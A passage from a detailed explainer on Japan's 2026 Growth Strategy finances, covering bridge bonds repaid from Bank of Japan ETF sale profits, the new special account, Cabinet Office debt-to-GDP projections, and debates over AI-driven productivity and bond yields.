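Nagahama's concern is reasonable, but a cut to the requests would not prove him right. If the draft budget contained 9 trillion of the 12.2 trillion yen requested in the general account, or 74%, the cut might reflect rigid screening or might just remove the padding that Doi suspected. The number of years of funding each project receives would be better evidence. If most projects receive one year's funding and a promise of another review next summer, the Framework will have changed little for companies, even if the total is large.

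### Following one yen through the special account

The special account is formally part of the Framework, though news reports often describe it separately. Takaichi's government wants it for "fields that are especially important to economic security", a phrase it has not fully defined. Katayama's paper refers to a November 2025 economic package in which the Cabinet gave shipbuilding, quantum technology and critical minerals as examples.

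Bridge bonds pay for spending before the revenue to cover it comes in. The finance ministry classifies them differently from bonds that only cover a deficit, according to *Japan plans ‘bridging bonds’ to fund investment initiatives*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Star. Under the Basic Policy, the government can issue them for the new account once it has secured several years of revenue, mainly from sources other than taxes.

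One yen would pass through the account like this:

1. The government sells a bridge bond to an investor for one yen and puts the money in the special account.
2. A ministry pays the yen as a subsidy, for example to a shipyard, which adds its own money and builds a new dock.
3. The Bank of Japan sells share funds for more than it paid for them. At prices in late September 2026, it would need to sell funds that had cost it 0.49 yen for 1.49 yen to make a profit of one yen.
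4. The bank adds the profit to its other income, subtracts its costs and dividends, and pays its surplus to the government, as the law requires.
5. The government moves the designated part of that payment to the special account and repays the investor with interest.

The shipyard could have its dock years before the revenue arrives, but the government would have to pay interest on the bond. At an assumed rate of 2% a year for five years, the government would need about 1.10 yen of revenue for each yen of subsidy.

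Takaichi told the growth council on 6 November that the "additional gains" from the central bank's faster share sales would pay for the new special account. Her promise covers only the extra profit, not everything the bank earns from the sales. EconoTimes' *Japan Plans Bridge Bonds to Be Repaid From Bank of Japan ETF* (2026) noted that officials had not set the account's total funding or named its projects.

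The government will leave bridge bonds out of its main measures of debt, on the grounds that the designated revenue balances them over time. Hoshino saw a possible loophole, because the government could spend more without visibly affecting its own target if it stretched the definition of economic security or accepted weak promises of revenue. The bonds would still be debts, and if the revenue fell short, the state would have to repay investors with other money.

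### How much the share sales could bring in

The Bank of Japan spent more than a decade buying exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold shares in many companies, to support the economy. On 30 October it decided to sell them faster from January 2027, which would complete the sales in about 43 years instead of 112, according to *经济学家：日本央行加快ETF出售节奏 或为高市早苗支出计划提供资金支持* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

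The bank will raise its yearly sales from about 330 billion yen to 860 billion yen. These are book values, meaning what the bank originally paid. A second report, 金融界's *高市早苗盯上央行巨额浮盈，拟用ETF出售收益加码战略产业* (2026), cautions that they are neither the cash the bank will receive nor its profit.

The profit can be estimated from the bank's accounts. 金融界's *日本央行ETF持仓浮盈半年飙涨33%！加速变现或为充盈日本政府“钱袋子”* (2026) reports that the bank's ETFs were worth 113.1 trillion yen at the end of September, including 76 trillion in unrealised gains. Their book value, which is what the bank paid for them, must therefore be about 37.1 trillion yen. The gain is about 2.05 yen for each yen of book value (76 ÷ 37.1).

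| Amount a year | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.86 trillion yen | Original cost of the ETFs that the bank will sell |
| 2.6 trillion yen | Cash from selling them at September prices |
| 1.8 trillion yen | Profit on those sales |
| 1.1 trillion yen | Extra profit compared with the old pace, which the government has designated for the account |

The last amount, about $6.7 billion, comes from multiplying the extra 530 billion yen of book value by 2.05. The economist Taro Kimura estimated the additional income at about 800 billion yen a year. The bank's unrealised gains grew by 33% between March and September, so his estimate may rest on older share prices. The same calculation with the March gains gives about 820 billion yen.

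When share prices change, the revenue changes by a larger percentage because the bank's original cost stays fixed. As a simplification, the next table holds prices constant for all 14 years from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2040.

| Share prices compared with September 2026 | Extra profit a year | Total to fiscal 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% higher | 1.57 trillion yen | 22 trillion yen |
| Unchanged | 1.09 trillion yen | 15 trillion yen |
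| 30% lower | 0.60 trillion yen | 8 trillion yen |
| 50% lower | 0.28 trillion yen | 4 trillion yen |

A 30% fall in prices would cut the revenue by about 45%. At unchanged prices, the 15 trillion yen would cover 20% to 30% of the illustrative 50 to 75 trillion yen of public money for the whole strategy, before interest on the bonds. At the new pace, the bank will need 43 years to collect the 76 trillion yen of unrealised gains, although that total looks large enough to pay for all of the public share.

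#### Why the extra profit is partly future income

If share prices never changed, selling over 43 years instead of 112 would bring the bank the same total profit sooner. The government would receive more until about 2070 and nothing afterwards. *日銀ETFの巨額売却益で将来の日本財政をサポート､高市首相は重要分野での新たな特別会計の財源に位置付ける考え示す* (阿部, 2026) treats this as a question of how to share the gains fairly between people today and later generations. Spending the gains on a factory that is still productive in 2050 would be easier to defend than spending them on a subsidy that has no effect.

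The bank also gives up dividends on the shares it sells. Suppose dividends are 2% of the market value and prices do not change. After 14 years the bank would have sold an extra 22.6 trillion yen of ETFs at market value and would be losing about 450 billion yen a year in dividends, or around 40% of the extra yearly profit. The net gain to the state would shrink over time, even though the profit on the sales stayed the same.

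#### Why the central bank's surplus may not rise

The government receives the Bank of Japan's overall surplus, which has been falling. It was 1.55 trillion yen for April to September 2026, down 162 billion yen from a year earlier, according to 日本時事新聞's *日銀の上半期剰余金1兆5528億円に減少 当座預金の利払い1.9兆円* (2026). The bank paid 1.91 trillion yen in interest on commercial banks' deposits but earned 1.43 trillion yen on its long-term government bonds.

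Another trillion yen a year in interest costs would cancel out most of the extra profit from the ETFs. The government could still send the designated trillion to the special account, which would look fully funded, but the general budget would receive a trillion less than before and taxpayers would make up the difference.

#### Who else wants the money

In August, before the special account was proposed, Daishiro Yamagiwa, a senior tax official in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, suggested these gains as one way to pay for a cut in the consumption tax on food, according to 金融界's *日本自民党高层：央行ETF持仓或有助为减税提供资金* (2026). The tax cut would cost about 5 trillion yen a year, nearly five times the extra profit at September prices.

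A strategist at UBS SuMi Trust Wealth Management, a former Cabinet Office official, thought the bank's payments suited a multi-year project such as the special account better than a large temporary loss of tax. His view fits the amounts involved, since the profits would arrive in fairly small amounts over decades, while the tax cut would need a lot of money for two years. Takaichi's November statement seems to have settled the matter in favour of the special account, but only for the extra profit.

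### Bonds that already have their own revenue

Japan has used this kind of borrowing for three other purposes. The main difference between them is how reliable the repayment money is.

| Purpose | Legal basis | Source of repayment | Planned scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decarbonisation (GX) | GX Promotion Act, 2023 | A levy on fossil fuels from fiscal 2028 and payments by power companies for emission allowances from fiscal 2033 | About 20 trillion yen of bonds over ten years |
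| AI and semiconductors | 2025 amendments to the laws on information processing and special accounts | Mainly income from state investments, including dividends on shares such as those of the telecoms company NTT | Part of at least 10 trillion yen of public support to fiscal 2030 |
| Childcare | 2024 amendments to the childcare support law | Contributions that people pay with their health insurance from fiscal 2026 | Enough to cover the gap until contributions reach about 1 trillion yen a year in fiscal 2028 |

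These are planned amounts, not the amounts sold so far. The government sold the first decarbonisation bonds, about 1.6 trillion yen, in February 2024. The finance ministry's yearly plan for government bonds lists the current total for each type on a separate line.

The bonds for decarbonisation and childcare have the firmest backing, because companies and households must make the payments by law and the Diet can raise the rates if revenue is too low. The cost is also visible because companies and households are billed for it.

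The new account would be closer to the arrangement for AI and chips, because both rely on income from assets that the state or its central bank already owns. This is easier politically because nobody pays a new charge, but it is riskier because the government cannot control share prices. The Bank of Japan chose to sell gradually to avoid disturbing the stock market. In a crash, each sale would bring in less, and the bank might also slow or stop its sales.

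Adding the money raised by any of these bonds to the spending it funds would count it twice. If the government sells 1 trillion yen of AI and chip bonds and gives the money to chipmakers, public support is 1 trillion yen, not 2 trillion. The revenue that later repays the bonds is not additional support either.

### Which account AI spending draws on

Public money for AI will mostly come through the existing AI and chip arrangement and the general account, and probably not through the new special account. All of it can count towards the Framework, which is a budget category rather than an account.

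The government currently funds AI and chips through the energy special account, which already managed the decarbonisation money. That money probably also pays for Noetra's grant. Katayama included the account's AI and chip requests in the Framework's 14.2 trillion yen total. Projects by other ministries, such as AI for hospitals or schools, are presumably funded from the general account.

The government has described the new special account as coming after the ones for decarbonisation and for AI and chips, which suggests that it is for other fields. The draft action plan supports this reading. It lists semiconductors, vertical AI and data centres among today's sources of income, and physical AI among tomorrow's. A separate economic security group includes shipbuilding, critical minerals, submarine cables, rockets and satellites.

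According to the draft, the groups also overlap, so this is not conclusive. Chips are important to economic security, and a later decision could move some of them. The government has designated revenue for a new economic security account, but it is not clear that share sales will pay for Japan's AI.

The quickest way to check a particular project is to look at which account the ministry's budget documents name, such as エネルギー対策特別会計 (the energy special account) or 一般会計 (the general account). A project in the general account may still be outside the Framework, so it is also necessary to check for the Framework's label, 「強く豊かな日本」投資枠.

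### Where the fiscal 2027 budget stands

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 | Cabinet approves rules for requests, with no ceiling for the Framework |
| 4 September | Finance ministry announces requests and its screening approach |
| 1 October | Takaichi says the special account will start with the fiscal 2027 budget |
| 30 October | Bank of Japan decides to sell ETFs faster |
| 6 November | Takaichi designates the extra profits for the special account |
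| 24 November | Government presents draft guidelines for the budget |
| Late December | Draft budget and growth action plan due |
| 1 January 2027 | Faster ETF sales begin |
| 1 April 2027 | Fiscal 2027 begins |

Under the November guidelines, ministries should reserve supplementary budgets for needs such as disaster response. On the same day, Takaichi ordered a second supplementary budget for fiscal 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *来年度予算の基本方針原案、補正頼みから当初予算中心へ 首相は今年度2次補正の編成も指示* (2026).

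The order does not necessarily break her promise. Katayama's June paper allowed another supplementary budget if it covered only urgent needs and, in principle, added no bonds. But Hoshino had already said the reform would be pointless if the initial budget grew and the supplementary budget remained. A fair judgment of the fiscal 2027 budget therefore requires adding the initial and supplementary budgets together, as Katayama did for the previous year.

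Tax is the other large unknown. By mid-November the lower house had passed the bill to cut the consumption tax on food. The bill rules out funding the cut with deficit-covering bonds, but Doi pointed out that the government had not explained how else it would pay. The cut would cost about 5 trillion yen a year, equal to 41% of the Framework requests in the general account. Any other revenue the government uses for it will not be available for investment.

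A reporter questioning Katayama in September said Takaichi had also told an interviewer that she wanted to keep new bonds for fiscal 2027 to around 40 trillion yen. The draft budget will show whether that was possible, though it may list bridge bonds separately from the bond total.

The special account also needs a law, because Japan creates special accounts by statute and the government would need legal authority to issue the bridge bonds. The government usually submits such bills to the Diet early in the year with the budget, and this one would probably amend the Act on Special Accounts (特別会計に関する法律). The bill should specify what Takaichi's announcement left open: which fields qualify, how officials will calculate the "additional" profit, when the last bond must be repaid, and which budget pays if share prices fall.

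## Testing whether the borrowing is affordable

The government's projections show Japan's government debt continuing to fall relative to GDP only if the Growth Strategy raises growth. The debt is about 188% of GDP in fiscal 2026. By fiscal 2040 it would be about 171% if the strategy works fully, 175% if partly, and 191% if it increases demand but not productivity. In the last two cases, the ratio would be rising by then.

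These figures are calculated from productivity growth and extra spending that officials chose in advance, so they are not forecasts. The assumptions need checking before the results.

### The three cases

The Cabinet Office's *Medium- to Long-Term Economic and Fiscal Projections under Japan's Growth Strategy* (24 June 2026) adds 10 trillion yen (about $62 billion) a year, in constant prices, to central government spending from fiscal 2027. The 10 trillion is a working assumption and does not measure the public share of the 370 trillion yen. In the first year it includes about 2.6 trillion yen for disaster resilience and defence that was already in the January projection, so about 7.4 trillion is new.

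The three cases differ in what the country gets for the money:

- Full success (officially "Growth Strategy Achieved Case I"): companies invest much more, research pays off, and workers and capital move to better uses.
- Partial success ("Case II"): companies invest more because of AI and the roadmaps, but the newest technologies bring less than hoped.
- Demand only ("Projection of Current Trend Case"): the state spends the money, but companies invest no faster than in the past.

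The June paper shows the debt ratios only as lines on a chart, so the table uses the Cabinet Office's 30 July update, which gives yearly figures for the same three cases. All rows are for fiscal 2040 unless marked.

| | Full success | Partial success | Demand only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real growth | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Nominal growth (including inflation) | 3.4% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Long-term market interest rate | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
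| Average interest rate on all the debt | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| GDP, July update | 1,074 trillion yen | 1,044 trillion yen | 930 trillion yen |
| GDP, June projection | nearly 1,100 trillion yen | about 1,040 trillion yen | about 900 trillion yen |
| Budget balance before interest, share of GDP | +1.3% | +1.0% | −0.2% |
| Debt-to-GDP ratio | 170.6% | 174.6% | 190.6% |
| Lowest debt ratio, and when | 170.6%, fiscal 2040 | 173.4%, fiscal 2036 | 180.1%, fiscal 2030–31 |

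The main change between June and July was better tax revenue. For fiscal 2027, officials had expected a deficit before interest of 2.1 trillion yen and now expect a surplus of 1.4 trillion, even with the extra spending. In the partial-success case, the debt ratio is now projected to start rising in the late 2030s instead of the mid-2030s.

The debt ratios exclude bridge bonds, but the June GDP figures include the growth that spending funded by those bonds would bring. Including the bonds for reconstruction, decarbonisation, and AI and chips would raise the fiscal 2040 ratio in the full-success case from 170.6% to 173.7%. Neither figure includes borrowing by the planned special account.

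Private economists are less hopeful than the government. The Cabinet Office compared its cases with a survey of about 40 forecasters. For fiscal 2033 to 2037, real growth in both success cases is above the average of the eight most optimistic forecasters, while growth in the demand-only case is about the same as the average of the eight most pessimistic. A typical private forecast is therefore between partial success and demand only, and in that range the debt ratio turns upward before 2040.

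### The debt rule, step by step

Three things happen to the debt ratio in a year:

1. Interest makes the existing debt grow. At an interest rate of 2%, 100 yen of debt becomes 102.
2. The government adds its deficit before interest, or subtracts its surplus. Economists call this the primary balance.
3. GDP grows too. If it grows faster than the debt, the ratio falls.

Together, these steps give a simple approximation:

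Change in the debt ratio = (interest rate − growth rate) × existing debt ratio + deficit before interest

The interest rate here is the average the government pays on all its debt, and the growth rate includes inflation. Because Japan's debt is almost twice its GDP, each percentage point of difference between the two rates changes the debt-to-GDP ratio by nearly two points a year. In a country with debt of 60% of GDP, the same difference would change the ratio by 0.6 points.

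#### An example in which one point reverses the result

For fiscal 2026, the Cabinet Office puts GDP at 689.3 trillion yen, debt at 1,293 trillion yen (187.6% of GDP) and the deficit before interest at 1.2 trillion yen. Suppose all of this debt already carried 2.77% interest, the average long-term market rate in the first half of July, and GDP grew by 3%, the official forecast for fiscal 2026.

After a year, interest and the deficit would raise the debt to 1,330 trillion yen. GDP would be 710 trillion, so the ratio would fall slightly, to 187.3%.

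| Assumption | Debt after a year | GDP after a year | Debt ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth 3%, interest 2.77% | 1,330 trillion yen | 710 trillion yen | 187.3% | Down 0.3 points |
| Growth 2%, interest 2.77% | 1,330 trillion yen | 703 trillion yen | 189.2% | Up 1.6 points |
| Growth 3%, interest 3.77% | 1,343 trillion yen | 710 trillion yen | 189.2% | Up 1.6 points |

If growth were one percentage point lower, or the interest rate one point higher, the debt ratio would rise instead of falling slightly. If that continued for ten years, the ratio would be more than 15 points higher.

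#### Why the ratio is still falling

Japan's actual position is much more comfortable than the one in the example, because the government still pays the low rates of earlier years on most of its bonds. The average rate is about 1.2% in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the Cabinet Office expects an average rate of 1.3% and growth of 3.9%, so the debt ratio should fall by almost 5 points even with the additional 10 trillion yen.

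That advantage shrinks as bonds fall due and the government replaces them at current rates. In the full-success case, the average rate reaches 3.4% in fiscal 2040, the same as growth. The market rate by then is 3.8%, so the average would keep rising. It would also be above growth in the other two cases. Japan would need a lasting surplus before interest just to stop the debt-to-GDP ratio from rising.

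In his August analysis of the update, Hoshino attributes the lower debt in the high-growth cases to the years it takes for higher interest rates to apply to the whole debt. Faster growth brings those higher rates, but it also helps the debt ratio immediately. He concludes that high growth does not guarantee a falling debt ratio, because the result also depends on how far rates rise.

The formula stops matching the official figures towards 2040. With the interest rate equal to the growth rate and a surplus of 1.3% of GDP, the ratio should fall by 1.3 points in fiscal 2040, but in the Cabinet Office's tables it falls by only 0.1. The office explains that much of the surplus belongs to local governments. It assumes they use some of it to repay bonds on schedule and save the rest for future spending, so their savings grow but the national debt hardly shrinks.

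#### The official stress tests

The Cabinet Office also tested what would happen if long-term interest rates were half a percentage point higher throughout. The debt ratio in fiscal 2040 would be 4.4 points higher in every case. Even with full success, it would fall only until fiscal 2037, when it would be 174.3%, and then rise to 175.0% in 2040.

The growth test is less useful for judging the strategy because officials applied it only to the demand-only case. If productivity growth were half a percentage point lower than in that case, the debt ratio would reach 202.6%. No published test shows what would happen if companies invested as the government hopes but growth was lower than expected.

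Interest rates in the demand-only case may also be too low. The long-term rate falls from 3.0% in fiscal 2027 to 2.4% in 2040, although debt grows faster than the economy for most of that time. Slow growth usually lowers interest rates, but investors might want a higher return from a government whose plan had failed. Raising rates by half a percentage point would bring the debt ratio to 195.0%.

In the full-success case, debt would shrink relative to the economy, but interest payments from the general account would rise from 13.0 trillion yen in fiscal 2026 to 54.5 trillion in 2040. They would then take about 40% of tax revenue, compared with 16% now. In the demand-only case, the share would be 32% because interest rates would be lower.

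### Whether productivity growth can double

The main assumption is the rate of total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that does not come from more workers or equipment. It has averaged about 0.6% a year since late 2012. In both success cases it reaches 1.1% by about fiscal 2031, and with full success it reaches 1.4% by about 2036. Japan averaged roughly 1.4% from 1980 to early 1999, before its long period of deflation.

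AI directly accounts for only 0.2 points of this improvement, although it is often described as the source. The Cabinet Office took the contributions below, in percentage points a year, from earlier research.

| Source of faster productivity growth | By fiscal 2031 | By fiscal 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption of AI | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Large investments that replace old equipment | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Foreign companies investing in Japan | 0.1 | 0.1 |
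| Staff training | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Research and development | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Moving workers and capital to better uses | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Adding these sums to 0.6% gives 1.2% and 1.5%. Officials took off 0.1 points each time because some of the effects overlap.

AI also contributes indirectly, because moving workers and capital to better uses includes moving people into jobs that suit an economy with more AI. Even if that whole line were counted as AI, AI's contribution would be 0.4 of the 0.9 points, less than half.

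#### How officials estimated the effect of AI

The Cabinet Office derived the 0.2 points from an OECD study of the G7 countries by Filippucci and colleagues. They estimated that AI would add 0.51 points a year to growth in Japan's output per worker if it spread as fast as personal computers and the internet did, and 0.82 points if it spread as fast as mobile phones. The Cabinet Office divided both figures by 1.5 to convert them to total factor productivity, which gave 0.34 and 0.55, and attributed the difference, about 0.2, to the strategy.

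So the office did not add the 0.34 points that AI would bring at the slower pace. If that gain came on top of the 0.6% trend, the official assumption would be too cautious. But the trend covers years in which smartphones and online services were spreading, and AI may just replace them as the source of ordinary progress, in which case the trend would already include its gain.

#### Hirano and Matsuo

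Two AI specialists on the growth council disagreed about the estimate at the June meeting, according to the minutes. Miku Hirano said the fall in the debt ratio depended on productivity growth doubling from about 0.5%, where it had been stuck for more than 20 years. She expected most of that increase to come from AI, but said productivity would rise only once people used AI in their jobs, so she wanted more of the money to go towards adoption.

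Yutaka Matsuo thought AI's effect could be larger than estimated. He pointed to recent progress in AI agents and in AI's ability to write software, which he said would raise the figure if officials included it. He also said the result would depend on how much Japan changed the way it works, and advised starting where gains come easily.

Matsuo and Hirano agree on more than it first appears, because his argument is about what the technology can do and hers is about whether Japanese workplaces will use it. Better agents strengthen his case, since the OECD figures combine older research. But they don't resolve her doubt, because a company that still approves orders on paper gains little from an agent that could process them in seconds.

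Raising productivity growth from 1.1% to 1.4% lowers the debt ratio in fiscal 2040 by 4 points. The ratio is 16 points higher in the demand-only case, where productivity growth stays at 0.6%, than in the partial-success case. Productivity does not explain all of that gap, because companies also invest less and fewer people work in the demand-only case. Even so, the budget would suffer much more if Hirano's doubt is justified than it would benefit by 2040 if Matsuo is right.

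The Daiwa economists restated the requirement in the subtitle of their July report, saying that Japan would have to raise productivity faster than the United States.

### The change of fiscal target

Since 2001, Japanese governments have set targets for the primary balance, usually a year by which it should reach surplus. In April 2026, Takaichi announced a new main target, a steady fall in the debt ratio, and the Cabinet adopted it in July's Basic Policy. The government will still check the primary balance, but over several years, and will accept a temporary deterioration.

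*経済財政諮問会議（2026 年 6 月 25 日）解説* (永濱, 2026) lists this as the first of five principles for the new budget system. The others cover budgets that keep up with prices, the Investment Framework, fewer supplementary budgets and market confidence.

Hoshino counted terms in the draft Basic Policy and found that it also dropped "fiscal consolidation" (財政健全化), which appeared 11 times in 2025. The draft used "fiscal sustainability" 13 times and "market confidence" nine times, while neither appeared in 2025. He thinks the government deliberately avoided a term that implies a surplus is healthy and a deficit unhealthy.

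The new target suits a government that wants to invest. Under the old one, ordinary budget money spent on a new port counted against the government like any other spending, even if the port later raised GDP. Under the new one, that growth counts in the government's favor because it lowers the ratio of debt to GDP. The new target also removes the pressure to cut spending in a bad year just to meet a deadline. The change matters less for AI and chips, because the government excludes its support for them from both measures.

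Its weakness is that the ratio can improve for reasons unrelated to good budgeting. In fiscal 2025 it fell from 193.4% to 188.4%. Under the debt rule, rising prices alone lowered it by about 6 points, more than the whole 5-point fall, while real growth lowered it by about 1.5 points. Inflation reduced the debt burden at the expense of people who held bonds or savings.

The ratio is also a late warning sign, because it can keep falling for years after market rates rise while old bonds hold down the average interest rate. The government wants the ratio to fall but has set no level for it to reach, so a fall of 0.1 points would technically count as progress. Anyone checking the target should also look at the primary balance, the average interest rate and the inflation rate.

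The old goal was within reach when the government replaced it. The latest estimate puts the fiscal 2025 primary deficit at 0.2 trillion yen, the smallest since the targets began. If the government runs the forecast surplus of 1.4 trillion yen in fiscal 2027, it will also have met the old goal, even with the extra spending.

### How much more Japan could borrow

Takuji Aida's case for spending far more than 10 trillion yen a year starts from the combined finances of companies and the government. Japanese companies, unusually, save more than they invest, and this surplus has roughly cancelled out the government's deficit. In his paper for the June meeting, Aida argues that the two should run a combined deficit of 5% of GDP, which would take about 30 trillion yen more public and private investment a year.

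His four scenarios for fiscal 2040 look like an argument that borrowing more leads to less debt.

| Combined saving of companies and government | Strength of companies' response, compared with the past | Nominal growth | Debt ratio in fiscal 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of GDP | 1 | 2.0% | 187% |
| −2.5% | 1.5 times | 3.0% | 167% |
| −3.75% | 2 times | 3.5% | 151% |
| −5% | 2.5 times | 4.0% | 131% |

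The second column matters most because it shows that as Aida increases the spending, he also assumes each yen of it persuades companies to invest more than before. If the last scenario kept the response at its past strength, his equations would give a debt ratio of about 163% instead of 131%. The ratio would still fall, but that depends on growth of 4%, which is higher than in the government's full-success case. The scenarios also have no separate line for interest costs.

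A harsher test is to assume that a second 10 trillion yen a year brings no growth or tax revenue. If this spending started in fiscal 2027 and rose with 2% inflation, it would total about 160 trillion yen by fiscal 2040, or 15% of GDP in the full-success case. The debt ratio would be about 185% before interest on the additional borrowing, which would erase nearly all of the improvement since 2026. The actual outcome would probably fall between this and Aida's scenarios, since public investment usually brings some growth.

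#### The finance ministry's case for restraint

Charts that the finance ministry (財務省) published with its advisory council's June advice focus on interest costs. In a 2025 stress test, the ministry calculated that a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would bring interest payments in fiscal 2026 to about 12.9 trillion yen. The fiscal 2026 budget allocates 13.0 trillion yen for them.

The ministry's new test runs to fiscal 2035. Interest payments would be 35.9 trillion yen on its basic assumptions and 45.2 trillion yen if rates were one percentage point higher. The difference of 9.3 trillion yen is almost as much as all the assumed extra spending.

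The ministry says today's low average rate gives Japan a "bonus" of time and warns against waiting until it runs out. Japan has more time than some countries. About 44% of its bonds fall due within five years, compared with 68% of US government bonds, and its bonds have an average of 9.4 years left to maturity.

Another concern is who will buy the bonds. The Bank of Japan expects its holdings of government bonds to be 36% to 39% lower in March 2030 than in June 2024. By private estimates in the charts, it could shed 320 to 460 trillion yen of bonds by 2040, while banks have room for only about 100 to 300 trillion more. Households, insurers or foreign investors would have to buy the rest, probably at higher interest rates. Nagahama has suggested offering households better terms on bonds, as Italy has done.

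The two sides also disagree about whether the economy has spare capacity. The Cabinet Office estimated that output was 0.5% above its normal level in early 2026, and the ministry concludes that Japan is starting to face supply shortages. Aida wants to push output to 2% above normal, because he thinks companies invest properly only when demand is that strong. If labour and materials are already short, extra spending will mostly raise prices, at least until the new factories open.

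Japan's plan is exposed to two risks from outside the country that the IMF lists in its April 2026 outlook for the world economy, which the Cabinet Office cites. One is exaggerated hopes that new technology will raise productivity, and the other is the combination of high public debt and fragile financial markets.

#### Gross or net debt

Aida prefers to judge the government by its net debt, which is its debt minus the financial assets it owns. At the end of 2025, net debt was 67% of GDP in Japan and 105% in the United States. On his chart, Japan's figure is close to a level once associated with S&P's top credit rating, though this is his interpretation of past ratings, not S&P's.

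Net debt is useful for judging investment that creates an asset, such as a stake in Rapidus that the state could later sell. But much of what the Japanese state owns is money set aside for pensions, and when Aida counts the matching pension obligations as debt, net debt rises to 88%. A grant leaves the government with no financial asset, so most of the strategy's grants would look no cheaper if measured by net debt.

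Other council members were more cautious about using the projection to argue either way. Masazumi Wakatabe, an economist at Waseda University, said the government should update it as results come in and not treat it as a fixed ceiling. Ken Kobayashi, who heads the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, supported the investment but said public finances could not last without the markets' trust.

### What the bond market and the yen show

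The yield on ten-year government bonds, the usual measure of Japan's long-term interest rate, reached 2.79% on 19 May 2026, its highest in about 30 years. The 30-year yield reached a record 4.15% the same day. By 19 June the two yields had fallen to 2.645% and 3.835%. The ten-year yield averaged 2.77% in the first half of July.

The yen was also weak. It reached its low for the year on 28 July, a week after the Cabinet adopted the strategy, but by early December it had recovered to about its mid-June level.

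The timing does not support the simple explanation that the 370 trillion yen figure frightened investors. Yields peaked a month before NHK and Nikkei reported it. In early July they were slightly higher than when the reports appeared, which could reflect worry about the programme, but no higher than in May. But investors had known since Takaichi took office that she wanted to spend more, so part of the effect may have come well before the announcement.

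The finance ministry attributes the rise in yields to a solid economy, rising prices, the Bank of Japan's interest-rate increases and its smaller bond purchases. Aida gives five causes:

- Investors expect the new government's spending to keep nominal growth at about 3%.
- Governments around the world are competing to invest, which raises demand for long-term money.
- Banks earn interest on their deposits at the Bank of Japan, so they have less reason to buy bonds while rates are rising.
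- The Bank of Japan is buying fewer bonds.
- Public pension funds collect long-term savings and invest half of them abroad.

Only the first cause is specific to Takaichi's policies, and Aida sees it as good news. Neither he nor the ministry estimates how much of the rise is due to the Growth Strategy. The war between Iran, Israel and the United States, which lasted from late February to June, probably contributed too, because it roughly doubled oil prices by late March and Japan imports most of its energy.

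The yen is an even poorer measure of confidence in the programme. Aida's paper mentions a recent currency intervention of about 10 trillion yen, so the exchange rate partly reflected official purchases. He considers the weak yen helpful because it makes investing in Japan cheaper, and he fears that a hasty interest-rate increase would end the recovery in investment. Kobayashi told the same meeting that the weak yen raises costs for small companies and asked the government to correct it.

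Why yields rise matters as much for the debt as how far they rise. If they rise by a percentage point because investors expect a point more growth, the two cancel out in the debt rule, and the government even benefits for some years because it refinances its debt gradually. If they rise because investors fear inflation or doubt that Japan will control its debt, the government pays more interest without matching growth. When yields jump, it is therefore worth checking whether growth forecasts have risen too.

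The July projection includes an average long-term rate of 2.7% for fiscal 2026 and 3.0% for fiscal 2027. The finance ministry publishes the current ten-year yield every business day under the heading 国債金利情報. If the yield stayed near 3.5% through fiscal 2027, it would match the official half-point stress test, and the figures to use would be 175.0% for full success, 178.9% for partial success and 195.0% for demand only. The Cabinet Office plans to publish new projections every six months, so the next should appear in early 2027, after the government has replaced the assumed 10 trillion yen with an actual budget.
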